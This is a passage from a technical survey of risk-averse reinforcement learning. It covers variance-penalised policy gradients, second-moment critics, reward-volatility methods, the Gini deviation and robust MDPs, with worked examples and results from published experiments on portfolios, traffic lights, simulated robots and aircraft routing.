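Both step sizes shrink over time, but β shrinks faster than α, so the policy eventually changes slowly enough for J̃ to settle near the current policy's mean. Because J̃ comes mostly from earlier runs, it is almost independent of the latest one, and the bias disappears in the limit. In the gamble with J̃ = 0.5, a win contributes 8 − 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 to the estimated slope of the variance, and the average is again 1.

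Tamar and colleagues prove that the parameters converge with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective, but a local optimum can still exceed the variance limit. If the limit on the gamble's variance is 0.5, the best policy gambles with probability 0.29. But at x = 1, where the agent always gambles, the slope of the variance is zero while the mean is still rising. An agent that starts close enough to x = 1 will therefore end up there, with twice the permitted variance. Tamar and colleagues suggest raising λ in stages and starting each stage from the previous solution, but an agent that has reached x = 1 would stay there at every stage.

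Apart from the policy's parameters, the agent stores only J̃ and Ṽ, which both describe the whole task from the starting state. It has no value for any other state, so Gehring and Precup's objection about the value function applies to this method, as it does to an ordinary policy gradient method without a critic. Their objection about computation does not apply to a single update, since the variance adds only a few multiplications to each run.

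### Liquid and non-liquid assets

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio problem in which an investor holds two kinds of asset. The liquid one, such as short-term treasury bills, pays a fixed interest rate, and the investor can sell it at any time. The non-liquid one pays a rate that switches at random between a high and a low level. The investor can't sell it until a fixed number of steps have passed, and it sometimes defaults.

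At each step the investor either puts a fixed fraction of the available cash into the non-liquid asset or does nothing. The state consists of the liquid share of the portfolio, the share that will mature after each possible number of steps, and how far the current interest rate is from its average. The reward is the logarithm of the investment return.

The experiment compared three policies. The first was trained to maximise the mean return, the second to maximise the mean with a variance of at most 20, and the third to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. The results were published as a chart of the return distributions, without means or variances. The first policy took more risk and earned more than the second. The third almost never bought the non-liquid asset.

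Tamar and colleagues found this extreme caution surprising and suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent. One explanation is that when one asset is nearly riskless, the ratio strongly favours holding little else. For example, an investment with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 100, while one with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 has a ratio of 20.

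Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018) reran the portfolio task in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* and did publish figures. They chose λ separately for each algorithm by grid search.

| Algorithm | Mean return | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the mean alone | 29.17 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| Tamar and colleagues | 28.58 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Liu and colleagues | 29.75 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

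Tamar and colleagues' method roughly halved the variance and lowered the mean by 2%. Even the riskiest policy in the table has a variance far below 20, so the settings must have been different, and these figures can't fill the gap in the 2012 results.

The new algorithm had both the lowest variance and the highest mean. A plain policy gradient that fully maximised the mean would do at least as well on it as a cautious policy of the same form, so the plain version had evidently not reached the best mean. The table therefore reflects how well each algorithm converged as well as its objective. In another of their tests, in which a buyer decides when to accept a fluctuating cost, Tamar and colleagues' method lowered the standard deviation from 0.0075 to 0.0042 but almost doubled the average cost, from 1.48 to 2.86. Methods of this kind later failed on simulated robots.

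Liu and colleagues blame the two schedules, which are hard to tune. Their own algorithm avoids the product J∇J by using the identity

u² = max over y of (2uy − y²).

With u = J + 1/(2λ), maximising the penalised score is the same as maximising 2yu − y² − M over both θ and y. For a fixed y, this expression contains no product of averages, so one run gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The agent alternates between moving y towards u and changing the policy in the direction (2yR − R²)z. Xia and Yu's pseudo mean serves much the same purpose when the model is known.

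The policy update uses 2yR − R² as the reward of the run, which is largest at R = y and falls as R rises above y. At the optimum, y is the same cut-off above which extra reward lowered the score in the coin game. An agent trained this way can therefore also learn to refuse reward after good luck, if its state includes what it has already earned.

### A second moment for every state

A critic that estimated the variance from each state would show where in a task the risk lies. In 1982 Sobel derived a formula for this variance in discounted MDPs, and Tamar and colleagues extended it to tasks that end. Without discounting, the variance from a state is the variance of the next state's value plus the average variance from the next state.

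This resembles the Bellman equation but lacks monotonicity, a property that dynamic programming relies on. Lowering the variance at a later state can raise it at an earlier one. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent either to a state that pays 4 or to a state where it can choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 3 or 5 with equal probability. At that second state, the certain 0 has a variance of 0 and the gamble has a variance of 1. Measured from the start, however, choosing the certain 0 gives a variance of 4, while choosing the gamble gives 0.5. A planner that minimised the variance state by state would therefore choose the certain 0 and end up with the higher overall variance.

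For a fixed policy the formula is still useful, and the second moment is easier to work with than the variance. The return from a state is the immediate reward r plus the later return R′, and (r + R′)² = r² + 2rR′ + R′². Taking averages gives

M(s) = r² + 2r Σ P(s, s′)v(s′) + Σ P(s, s′)M(s′),

where v is the ordinary value function and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. With discounting, the middle term is multiplied by γ and the last by γ². The equation is linear in v and M, and the variance follows as M(s) − v(s)².

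A chain of two states shows how it works. State A pays 1, after which the agent stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. State B pays 2, after which the agent stays in B or the run ends, again with equal probability. For B:

v(B) = 2 + ½v(B), so v(B) = 4

M(B) = 4 + 2 × 2 × 2 + ½M(B), so M(B) = 24

The variance from B is 24 − 4² = 8. For A:

v(A) = 1 + ½v(A) + ½ × 4, so v(A) = 6

M(A) = 1 + 2 × 1 × 5 + ½M(A) + ½ × 24, so M(A) = 46

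The variance from A is 46 − 6² = 10. In the fishing-boat example, the discounted equation gives a second moment of 0.3 in the harbour, so the variance is 0.3 − 0.5² = 0.05, the same value given earlier for that policy.

### Learning the second moment from runs

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this equation into a learning rule. Their critic uses the ordinary temporal-difference error to learn v, and a second error to learn M:

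δ = r² + 2r × v(s′) + M(s′) − M(s)

They prove that both sets of estimates converge when the critic approximates v and M as weighted sums of features (numerical descriptions of a state). The equation for v does not involve M, so the critic learns the ordinary value function as it would in a method that does not account for risk. Gehring and Precup's second objection does not hold for this method.

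The second moment is noisier to learn. In the two-state chain, even when the estimates are correct, each step from A produces an ordinary error of 1 or −1 but a second-moment error of 13 or −13. The variance is also a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so overestimating M(A) by 5% makes the variance 23% too high.

The estimated variance can be negative. Tamar and colleagues give an example with 30 states in a row, where each step has a reward of −1 and moves the agent forward with probability 0.7 and back otherwise. They fitted a straight line to the value and a quadratic curve to the second moment, and the resulting variance was negative in the last two states. Constraining the fit to keep the variance non-negative corrected this.

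Their main experiment used a pinball maze, in which an agent steers a small ball around sharp obstacles to a target while random noise disturbs its speed. Each step reduces the return by 1. They first trained a nearly optimal policy for the average return, then used their method to estimate the standard deviation of the return from every part of the maze, with 3,000 runs from random starting points. For comparison, they also calculated the standard deviation directly at 2,500 points, with 500 runs from each, or 1,250,000 in total. The direct method is wasteful because it uses each run only for the point where the run began, but even allowing for this, their method needed far fewer runs.

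The value of a position was roughly proportional to its distance from the target, but the standard deviation was highest in an area before the first turn, higher even than at the point farthest from the target. The value function alone does not reveal this dangerous area. Tamar and colleagues left open how an agent should use a map of the standard deviation to improve its policy, since choosing the least variable action in each state can fail.

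### Critics that guide the policy

Later in 2013, two groups used a second-moment critic to guide a policy gradient. In *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms* (2013), Tamar and Mannor split the squared return at the moment of each action:

(past + future)² = past² + 2 × past × future + future²

The action can change only the future part of the return. To judge its effect on the second moment, the agent needs the reward collected so far, the value of the action and the second moment of the return that follows it. A critic can learn the last two from a single run. As in the 2012 method, a running estimate of the mean return from the start is used for J in the product J∇J.

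Tamar and Mannor prove convergence to a local optimum of the true objective, even if the critic's estimates are approximate, provided that the critic's features include the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions. These gradients average to zero over the actions in each state, so a critic with no other features can estimate how the actions compare with each other, but not how good the state itself is. To recover the value function, a designer has to add further features.

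Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh studied discounted MDPs with no final state in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2013). An extended version, *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014), describes the method in more detail. In their formula, the gradient of the second moment depends on the gradient of the value at every state the agent might reach, which is impractical to estimate.

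The algorithm runs two simulations, one with the current policy and one with all the policy's parameters changed slightly at random. The critic estimates the value and the second moment at the starting state for both policies. Dividing the differences between these estimates by the change in each parameter gives an estimate of the gradient. This takes two evaluations for any number of parameters, whereas changing one parameter at a time would take 200 for a policy with 100 parameters.

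The method also adjusts λ, raising it while the variance is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. It therefore needs three step-size schedules, so that the critic learns fastest, then the policy, then λ. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove that the parameters converge to a local solution that respects the limit, as long as λ stays below a preset maximum.

### Traffic lights

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithms on simulated traffic lights in a two-by-two grid of junctions. The state is the queue length in each lane and the time since that lane's light turned red. The agent chooses which lights are green. Its cost is a weighted sum of queues and waiting times that gives priority to the main roads, which carry twenty times as much traffic as the side roads. With up to 20 vehicles per lane there are about 10³² states, so the critic has to use features instead of a table.

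Each algorithm trained for 500 iterations, with 150 simulated steps for each policy it tried. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh then fixed the policy and ran 50 test simulations. The cautious algorithms had a higher average cost than the ordinary ones and a lower variance. Both kinds had about the same number of vehicles reaching their destination and about the same average wait at junctions. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh report these results only in charts.

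The aim was to make delays more predictable for drivers, but the test measured the variance of the total cost rather than of individual waits. In the discounted version, γ was 0.9, so costs after the first 22 steps were given less than a tenth of their full weight. A policy could therefore meet the variance limit by keeping costs steady at the start of each run.

The convergence proof assumes that λ eventually changes far more slowly than the policy. After 500 iterations, the policy's step size was less than five times that of λ. The charts still show the policy parameters settling quickly, but the proof does not explain why they would in such a short run.

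### How many samples the methods need

The 2012 and 2013 proofs cover only what happens as the number of samples grows without limit. They give no finite-sample bound, which would cap the error after a given number of samples, so they don't show how long learning takes.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues proved that after N runs of their algorithm, the expected squared gradient of their objective is at most a constant divided by √N, if the policy is taken from a randomly chosen iteration. A small gradient means the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer help. The standard bound for stochastic gradient ascent on the mean alone has the same form. In tasks that end, the variance penalty therefore does not worsen the rate, though it may increase the constant.

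The bounds are much weaker for the method with two simulations. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, Sangadi, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2024) analysed a version with λ fixed. They first showed that if the critic averages its later estimates, its mean squared error after t updates is at most proportional to 1/t, the same rate as for an ordinary critic.

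An ordinary critic of this kind can use a step size that does not depend on the task. The equation for the second moment, however, also contains the value function. Because of this extra term, Sangadi and colleagues could prove the rate only for a step size that depends on properties of the task the learner usually does not know. They removed this dependence by shrinking the estimates slightly towards zero at every update.

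For the whole algorithm, Sangadi and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient after n policy changes is at most proportional to n^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many changes. Each change uses about n samples for each of the two policies, so the total number of samples grows 256-fold. Bringing the squared gradient down to ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ policy changes and ε⁻⁸ samples. The paper gives the total number of samples as on the order of ε⁻⁴, but that figure counts only the policy changes.

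Even this bound assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that the critic's features can represent the value and the second moment exactly, and that samples are drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution of states. A real agent observes consecutive steps instead. The result also guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the policy there may not be good.

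Most of the slowness comes from the two simulations. A small change to the parameters makes the estimated gradient more accurate on average, but it also magnifies the noise, because the agent divides by the size of the change. Sangadi and colleagues know of no finite-sample bound for this kind of actor-critic even when the objective is the mean alone, so they cannot say how much of the slowness is due to the variance. But an agent that maximises the mean does not need the second simulation, because the ordinary policy gradient works. They add that it also works for the per-step variance, whose gradient does not contain the troublesome term.

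## Simulated robots trained for steady reward

The variance of a return is hard to learn because squaring the return multiplies every reward in the run by every other. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) avoided these products in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* by penalising the variance of per-step rewards, which they call reward volatility.

The method uses endless runs and a discount factor γ below 1. It picks step t at random with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so early steps count for more, as they do in the return. The reward r at that step has mean m, which equals (1 − γ) times the expected return. The agent maximises m minus λ times the variance of r.

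### Risk along the way

Bisi and colleagues argue that variation in reward from step to step is often the risk people care about. An investor who looks at a fund once a year can ignore what happens in between, but a bank monitors its trading positions every day.

One of their examples is deterministic. An agent can go round a loop with gains and losses of about 1 or another with gains and losses of about 10, and the discounted total is zero for both. The variance of the return is also zero for both, but the per-step variance is 1/γ for the first loop and 100/γ for the second. If the second loop had a slightly higher return, an agent penalised for the variance of the return would always choose it, while an agent penalised for per-step variance could still choose the first.

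The per-step variance is also easier to learn because the squared deviations add up from step to step, like an ordinary cost. For a given policy, they obey the equation

X(s, a) = (r − m)² + γ × (average X at the next state and action).

This is a Bellman equation with (r − m)² in place of the reward, so a critic can learn X with the usual methods once it has an estimate of m.

Bisi and colleagues' main algorithm, trust region volatility optimisation (TRVO), collects a batch of runs and changes the policy to raise the penalised score, but limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. They prove that with exact calculations the score never falls between updates. This would matter when training an agent on a live market or a real robot, but the practical version approximates the calculations and loses the formal guarantee.

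They tested a simpler version, without the limit on each update, on a variant of the 2012 portfolio problem. It balanced the mean and variance of the return almost exactly as well as the 2012 policy gradient, with lower per-step variance. They also trained TRVO to trade the S&P 500 index on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. For a given level of volatility, it earned more than a standard algorithm trained on rewards transformed by a risk-averse utility function.

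### How much the bound guarantees

Bisi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of variance are linked:

variance of the return ≤ per-step variance / (1 − γ)².

Multiplying the return by (1 − γ) gives a weighted average of the rewards in a run. The squared distance of this average from m is at most the weighted average of the rewards' squared distances from m, which proves the bound.

At γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000 times the per-step variance. Much of that factor comes from the return's larger scale, since the expected return is 100 times the mean reward. The return's standard deviation as a fraction of its mean therefore can't exceed the same ratio for the reward.

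The bound equals the true variance of the return for a machine that tosses a coin once to set its reward and then gives that reward at every step. If the rewards at different steps are independent, the variance of the return is about 50 times the per-step variance, and the bound is 199 times the true value. For a machine whose reward alternates between 1 and 0, the bound is about 2,500, but the true variance is 0.

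A lower per-step variance can even come with a higher variance of the return. Suppose an agent switches from the alternating machine to one that tosses a coin once and then pays either 0.1 or 0.9 at every step. The per-step variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but the variance of the return rises from 0 to 1,600. The bound is a useful guarantee only when the per-step variance is very small. To ensure that the return has a standard deviation of at most 1, the agent would have to reduce the standard deviation of the reward to 0.01.

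### Mean-variance policy iteration

The per-step objective is the average of a modified reward, r − λ(r − m)², where m is the mean reward under the agent's own policy. With λ = 0.5, a reward of 5 counts as 0.5 for an agent whose mean is 2 and as 5 for an agent whose mean is 5. The modified reward therefore changes with the policy, whereas standard MDP algorithms assume a fixed reward function.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this dependence with the identity that Liu and colleagues had used for the return. They replace m with an auxiliary number y, which gives the adjusted reward

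r − λr² + 2λry.

Like Xia and Yu's algorithm, their method alternates between two steps. It sets y to the current policy's mean reward per step, then looks for the policy that collects the most adjusted reward for that y. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out the second step, because the adjusted reward no longer depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised score never falls if each step finds its exact optimum.

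With λ = 0.5 and y = 2, rewards of 1, 3 and 5 become 2.5, 4.5 and 2.5, so the agent gains no more from a 5 than from a 1. The adjusted reward peaks at y + 1/(2λ), which is 3 here, and falls on both sides. A reward of 7 becomes −3.5, which is less than the agent gets for a reward of 0.

This can trap the method in a worse policy. Suppose the agent earns 2 at every step and could switch to earning 5. Neither policy has any variance, so the second is better. But while y is 2, a reward of 2 is adjusted to 4 and a reward of 5 to 2.5, so the agent doesn't switch. The same happens whenever switching would raise a constant reward by more than 1/λ.

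A planner who knows the model can avoid the trap by trying many values of y. A wrong y lowers a policy's score by λ(y − m)², so a fine enough grid will yield a nearly optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 0.5, trying 51 values spaced 0.2 apart finds a policy within 0.005 of the best score. Each value requires solving one ordinary MDP with the original states, since the agent does not need to remember its accumulated reward. Gehring and Precup's objection about computation is therefore weak for the per-step criterion when the planner accepts a near-optimal policy.

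Their other objection does apply. The critic in this method learns values of the adjusted reward, and nobody can recover the ordinary values from these because the adjustment gives rewards of 1 and 5 the same value. A designer could, however, train a second critic on the original reward.

### Eight simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used to compare learning algorithms for robots. They combined the method with TD3, a standard algorithm that maximises average reward, and compared the combination with TD3 alone on eight tasks. In most of these tasks, the agent balances a pole or moves a simulated body forward. The movements are normally deterministic, so Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action.

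Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm for a million steps in ten independent runs, with λ = 1, then measured the total reward of each trained agent over 100 episodes. The table shows the change relative to TD3 alone.

| Task | Mean return | Variance of the return | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +42% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +99% |
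| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +88% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +4% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +72% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +96% |

The cautious version scored better on mean minus variance in six tasks. It lowered the variance with almost no loss of mean return on the double pendulum, Swimmer and Hopper, but lost about half of the mean return on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant.

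The score makes the 44% loss of return look small. Variance is in squared units, and on HalfCheetah it was so much larger than the mean that TD3's score must have been negative. A robot that earned exactly 0 in every episode would have scored 0, an improvement of 100%, compared with 99% for the trained robot. The score does not show whether the loss of return is worthwhile, because that depends on how much the user values consistency.

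Increasing the penalty did not always make returns more consistent. On HalfCheetah, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the loss of mean return from 40% to 66%, but variance fell by about 95% at both settings. The cautious version won six tasks with λ = 0.5 and five with λ = 2.

The training departs from the theory in two ways. It makes one small policy update per step instead of finding the best policy for each y, and it sets y to the undiscounted average of the last 10,000 rewards. The proof that the score never falls therefore doesn't apply to this training. The penalty adds very little computation, because the agent only has to keep a running average and adjust each reward.

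Zhang and colleagues also tested TRVO, which they rebuilt on top of PPO, another standard algorithm. It beat TD3 on three tasks but lost more of the mean return. It lost 87% on HalfCheetah.

The methods that penalise the variance of the whole return hardly learned. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2012 policy gradient, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's two-simulation method and the 2018 algorithm of Liu and colleagues, all with neural networks and 16 parallel learners. Even after a search over λ and the step sizes, the learning curves stayed flat on every task, except for the 2018 algorithm on Reacher, where it did reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one cause is the squared return, which makes the updates very noisy because a return of 1,000 becomes a million. They also suspect that estimating a gradient from small changes to the policy works badly with neural networks. Some of the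 gap may come from the underlying algorithms, since the older methods were not built on TD3 or PPO.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) rejects MuJoCo as a test of such methods, on the grounds that it mixes model uncertainty with randomness in the environment. The paper instead uses a grid with a patch of noisy squares in the middle, where the average reward is the same as elsewhere. An agent that maximises only the mean reward has no reason to avoid the patch, so any avoidance must come from the penalty. In the robot tests, lower variance may just mean that the robot moves less.

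### When the goal looks like a risk

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, object that the adjusted reward can turn an agent away from what it should seek. They built a small maze in which every step costs 1 and the goal pays a fixed reward. The shortest route crosses a square that pays −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1. A longer route avoids that square, so its return has no variance.

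Mean-variance policy iteration found the safe route with a goal reward of 20 but failed with a goal reward of 40. Raising the goal reward adds no uncertainty, but it greatly lowers the adjusted reward for reaching the goal. Luo and colleagues used λ = 0.2, and an untrained agent that never reaches the goal has a y of about −0.1. With these values, the adjusted reward for reaching the goal is about −61 when the goal reward is 20, and about −282 when it is 40. Wandering until the time limit of 100 steps gives a total of about −95, so reaching the goal is better than wandering with a goal reward of 20 but worse with 40.

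The method's starting point is one cause, and the per-step criterion is another. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999 and no reward after the run ends, the safe route to a goal of 40 scores −0.29 under this criterion and wandering scores −0.11, so even a perfect optimiser would avoid the goal.

A smaller λ might have helped. The adjusted reward for a goal of 40 is positive when λ is below about 0.025, and the smallest value Luo and colleagues tried was 0.2. But a penalty that light might no longer keep the agent off the noisy square. Dividing all the rewards by a constant doesn't solve the problem either, because it changes the objective.

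The same weakness appeared in a simulated moon landing, where a successful landing gives a reward of 100. With λ = 0.2 and y near zero, that reward becomes about −1,900, and the agent did not learn to land. The methods that penalise the variance of the return also failed on this task.

### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent returns. The variance is half the average squared distance. A fair coin that pays 0 or 10 has a Gini deviation of 2.5. If the payments are ten times as large, the Gini deviation rises to 25 and the mean also grows tenfold. Changing the units of reward therefore does not change which policy is best, although it can when the variance is used.

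The measure also ensures that an agent with λ of at most 1 never gains by refusing reward after good luck, an advantage that Luo and colleagues do not mention. This is because the mean minus the Gini deviation equals the average of the lower of two independent returns (both are 2.5 for the coin), and raising a possible return can never lower that average. In the maze, however, they used λ = 1.2, which is outside this range.

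Their policy gradient estimates the Gini deviation by sorting the returns of a batch of runs. It learned the safe route in the maze with either goal reward. In the moon landing task, they added random rewards with a standard deviation of 90 to the right half of the ground. The Gini agent earned about as much as an ordinary policy gradient and landed on the left more often. The drawback is that it needs a batch of runs for each update, 50 in the maze and 30 in the landing task, while mean-variance policy iteration can update after every step.

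Mean-variance optimisation did better on simulated robots. Luo and colleagues added noisy rewards to one region of three MuJoCo tasks, and mean-variance policy iteration learned to avoid the region in all three. The method fails when the noise fades gradually as the robot moves forward. In two tasks of that kind, only the Gini agent clearly learned to keep moving.

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of the spread of the return and corrected a bias in the 2023 gradient estimate. Penalties based on variance again made the updates unstable. The Gini deviation and the gap between the mean return and the average of the worst returns gave the most consistent results.

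### Predictable but uneven rewards

Much of this dispute is about whether a reward that is uneven but fully predictable counts as risky. Bisi and colleagues say it can, because the reward varies along the way. Luo and colleagues say it does not, because the total is certain. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) take a position in between in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*. They want to penalise uncertainty about each payment, but not variation that is known in advance. They all work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and one of them, Vittori, helped develop TRVO.

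They show with a two-payment example how a preference for even payments can create risk. The agent chooses a number a. The first payment is random, with mean a and standard deviation a, and the second brings the total to 1. With a = 0, the agent receives 0 and then 1, with no uncertainty. The per-step penalty leads it to choose a = 0.25 instead, which makes the payments more even on average but makes both random.

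The same thing happens in a realistic task where a trader has to sell a million shares within five days. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly exposes the trader to market movements. A trader who cared only about avoiding uncertainty would sell everything at once. Agents trained with TRVO never did so, however large the penalty, because an immediate sale concentrates the loss in the first step.

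Cacciamani and colleagues therefore compare each reward with the expected reward at that time step. With this change, very cautious agents do sell everything at once.

Their version also behaves oddly when the length of a run is uncertain. They tested it on a grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 35, hitting an obstacle gives −35, every other step gives −1, and 8% of moves go in a random direction. Some agents could have entered the goal on the fourth step, but made two unnecessary moves and entered on the sixth. Random moves delay many runs, so the expected reward for the fourth step is low and a reward of 35 there counts as a large deviation. By the sixth step, most runs can reach the goal, so a reward of 35 is closer to the expected reward.

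With a very large penalty, the agents headed straight for an obstacle. Crashing reduces the total reward by 35. Avoiding the obstacles until the 35-step time limit would reduce it by the same amount, with some chance of a worse result, so crashing immediately is more predictable. Cacciamani and colleagues tried two other penalties that fall less heavily on unexpectedly high rewards. With these, the agents took some longer, safer routes to the goal, but did not entirely stop making the unnecessary moves.

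### Choosing actions from recorded data

Variance penalties may be more useful when the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Recordings often mix good and bad behaviour, so an action may have a high average reward only because of a few lucky runs.

Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, tested several ways of choosing among actions in this setting. Their agent generates several candidate actions, a critic estimates the whole distribution of returns for each, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest score. The penalty in this comparison applies to the variance of the return from the current state, not to the per-step variance. The table gives success rates on three maze tasks for simulated robots.

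| Rule for scoring an action | Humanoid, large maze | Ant, maze with teleports | Ant, exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77% | 38% | 84% |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | 80% | 46% | 85% |
| Average of the worst returns | 83% | 54% | 2% |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 87% | 71% | 93% |

The variance penalty achieved a higher success rate than the plain mean in every task, by 1 to 8 percentage points, whereas on HalfCheetah it had made returns more consistent but lowered their mean. Kang and Kwon had to tune the size of the penalty for each task, but their own rule, which gives more weight to lower returns, used the same setting in almost every task. In its idealised form, the rule with that setting scores an action by the average of the lowest of three independent returns, so it is closely related to the mean minus the Gini deviation.

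## Routing aircraft when storm probabilities are uncertain

A variance penalty is calculated from the same transition probabilities, or the same recordings, as the average it adjusts, so an error in them affects both. Worst-case planning addresses this weakness. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2005) independently developed its theory. Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

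Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, applied the method to an aircraft whose direct route may be blocked by a storm. Weather caused about 80% of US air traffic delay in June 2000 and June 2001. Dispatchers chose routes three to four hours ahead, using forecasts that had a storm detection probability of 0.28 and a false-alarm rate of 0.75. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted a detection probability of at least 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.20. Dispatchers usually treated any zone with a predicted storm as closed. On 19 May 2001, this left a large area of airspace unused even though the weather there turned out to be good.

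### A storm across the route

In the test problem, an aircraft has to fly 360 nautical miles at 480 knots, which takes 45 minutes on the direct route. A possible storm zone lies across that route, 160 miles from the start. It is 8 miles deep and extends 192 miles to either side. Weather updates arrive every 15 minutes, or every 120 miles of flight. A pilot within 15 minutes of the zone knows for certain whether it contains a storm.

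The estimated probability that a current storm will still be there at the next update is 0.8, and the estimate for one forming when there is none is 0.25. The state is the aircraft's position and the current weather in the zone, and each action selects the next waypoint on a grid. The planner minimises expected distance, which at constant speed is the same as minimising expected delay.

In a simplified version of the problem, the aircraft picks a heading for the first 120 miles, then learns whether the zone is clear, and the weather does not change after that. The table gives the extra distance as a percentage of the direct route.

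| Initial heading | Zone turns out clear | Zone turns out stormy |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0% | 65% |
| Towards one end of the zone | 16% | 47% |

Flying straight has a lower expected delay than heading for the end of the zone if the probability of a storm is below about 0.47. Under the estimated probabilities, the aircraft should therefore fly straight if there is no storm now, with an expected delay of 16%, and head for the end of the zone if there is one, with an expected delay of 41%. An error in the probabilities changes these figures, and a large enough error changes the best heading.

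### A separate set for each state and action

For each state s and action a, the planner replaces the row of transition probabilities with a set 𝒫(s, a) of all the distributions over next states that the planner considers possible. The opponent may choose any distribution from each set, regardless of its choices from the others. This independence makes the overall uncertainty set rectangular in the strictest sense.

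This independence can produce unrealistic models, such as one in which a storm is more likely when the aircraft flies straight than when it turns away, even though the aircraft's heading does not affect the weather. This makes no difference in the simplified flight, because a storm is bad for either heading and the opponent picks the highest probability for both.

Treating the uncertainty sets as independent does matter in the fishing-boat example. A single number p determined the chance of fish in both grounds, so a lower chance in the north meant a higher chance in the south. Because of that link, a skipper who tossed a coin could guarantee an expected return of 0.33. With independent sets, the chance of a catch is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 in the north and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the south. The opponent can combine 0.4 with 0.1, as if the shoal were in neither place half the time, and the best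 guarantee falls to 0.27, from always sailing north.

If the estimate of p = 0.75 is correct, always sailing north is also better than tossing the coin. The more pessimistic model therefore leads to the better policy here. Sets that preserve links between actions or states avoid such impossible combinations, but planning with them is harder.

### The robust Bellman equation

With independent sets, the Bellman equation needs only one addition, a minimum over the probabilities:

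v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′))

The equation describes a game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks a distribution from the set for that action, the next state is drawn at random from that distribution, and the game continues from there. The solution v is the robust value function. For the aircraft, v is a cost, so the agent minimises it and the opponent maximises it. The flight has a limited number of stages, so the planner can work backwards from the destination without discounting.

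If the task never ends, the planner can use value iteration as before. For the boat with independent sets, the harbour's value over successive sweeps is 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.263, approaching 0.267.

Grand-Clément proves that this always converges. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For any action and fixed probabilities, the discounted averages of the next state's value then differ by at most γd. The opponent's minimums also differ by at most γd, because the probabilities that are worst under one guess are also available under the other, where they give a result at most γd higher. The same argument applies to the agent's maximum. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as it does without an opponent.

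The agent also does not need to randomise. If the skipper sails north with probability x, the worst-case chance of a catch on each trip is 0.4x + 0.1(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. In general, the worst-case value of a random choice is a weighted average of the worst-case values of the individual actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Tossing a coin helped earlier only because the opponent had to choose one p for both grounds.

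For the same reason, it does not matter whether the agent or its opponent commits first. The opponent's best reply to each action does not depend on how often the agent uses that action, so the opponent gains nothing by seeing the policy in advance. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove this in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* for problems with a fixed number of stages and for discounted problems with an infinite horizon.

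### One inner problem by hand

The minimum inside the equation is the inner problem, and the planner must solve it for every state and action in every sweep. Suppose an action leads to three possible next states with values of 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The nominal expected value is 2 + 2.5 + 0 = 4.5.

A total-change set limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, here to 0.2. Probability taken from one state has to go to another, so each change counts twice and the opponent can move only 0.1. The most damaging move is from the best state to the worst, which makes the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and lowers the expected value to 3.5.

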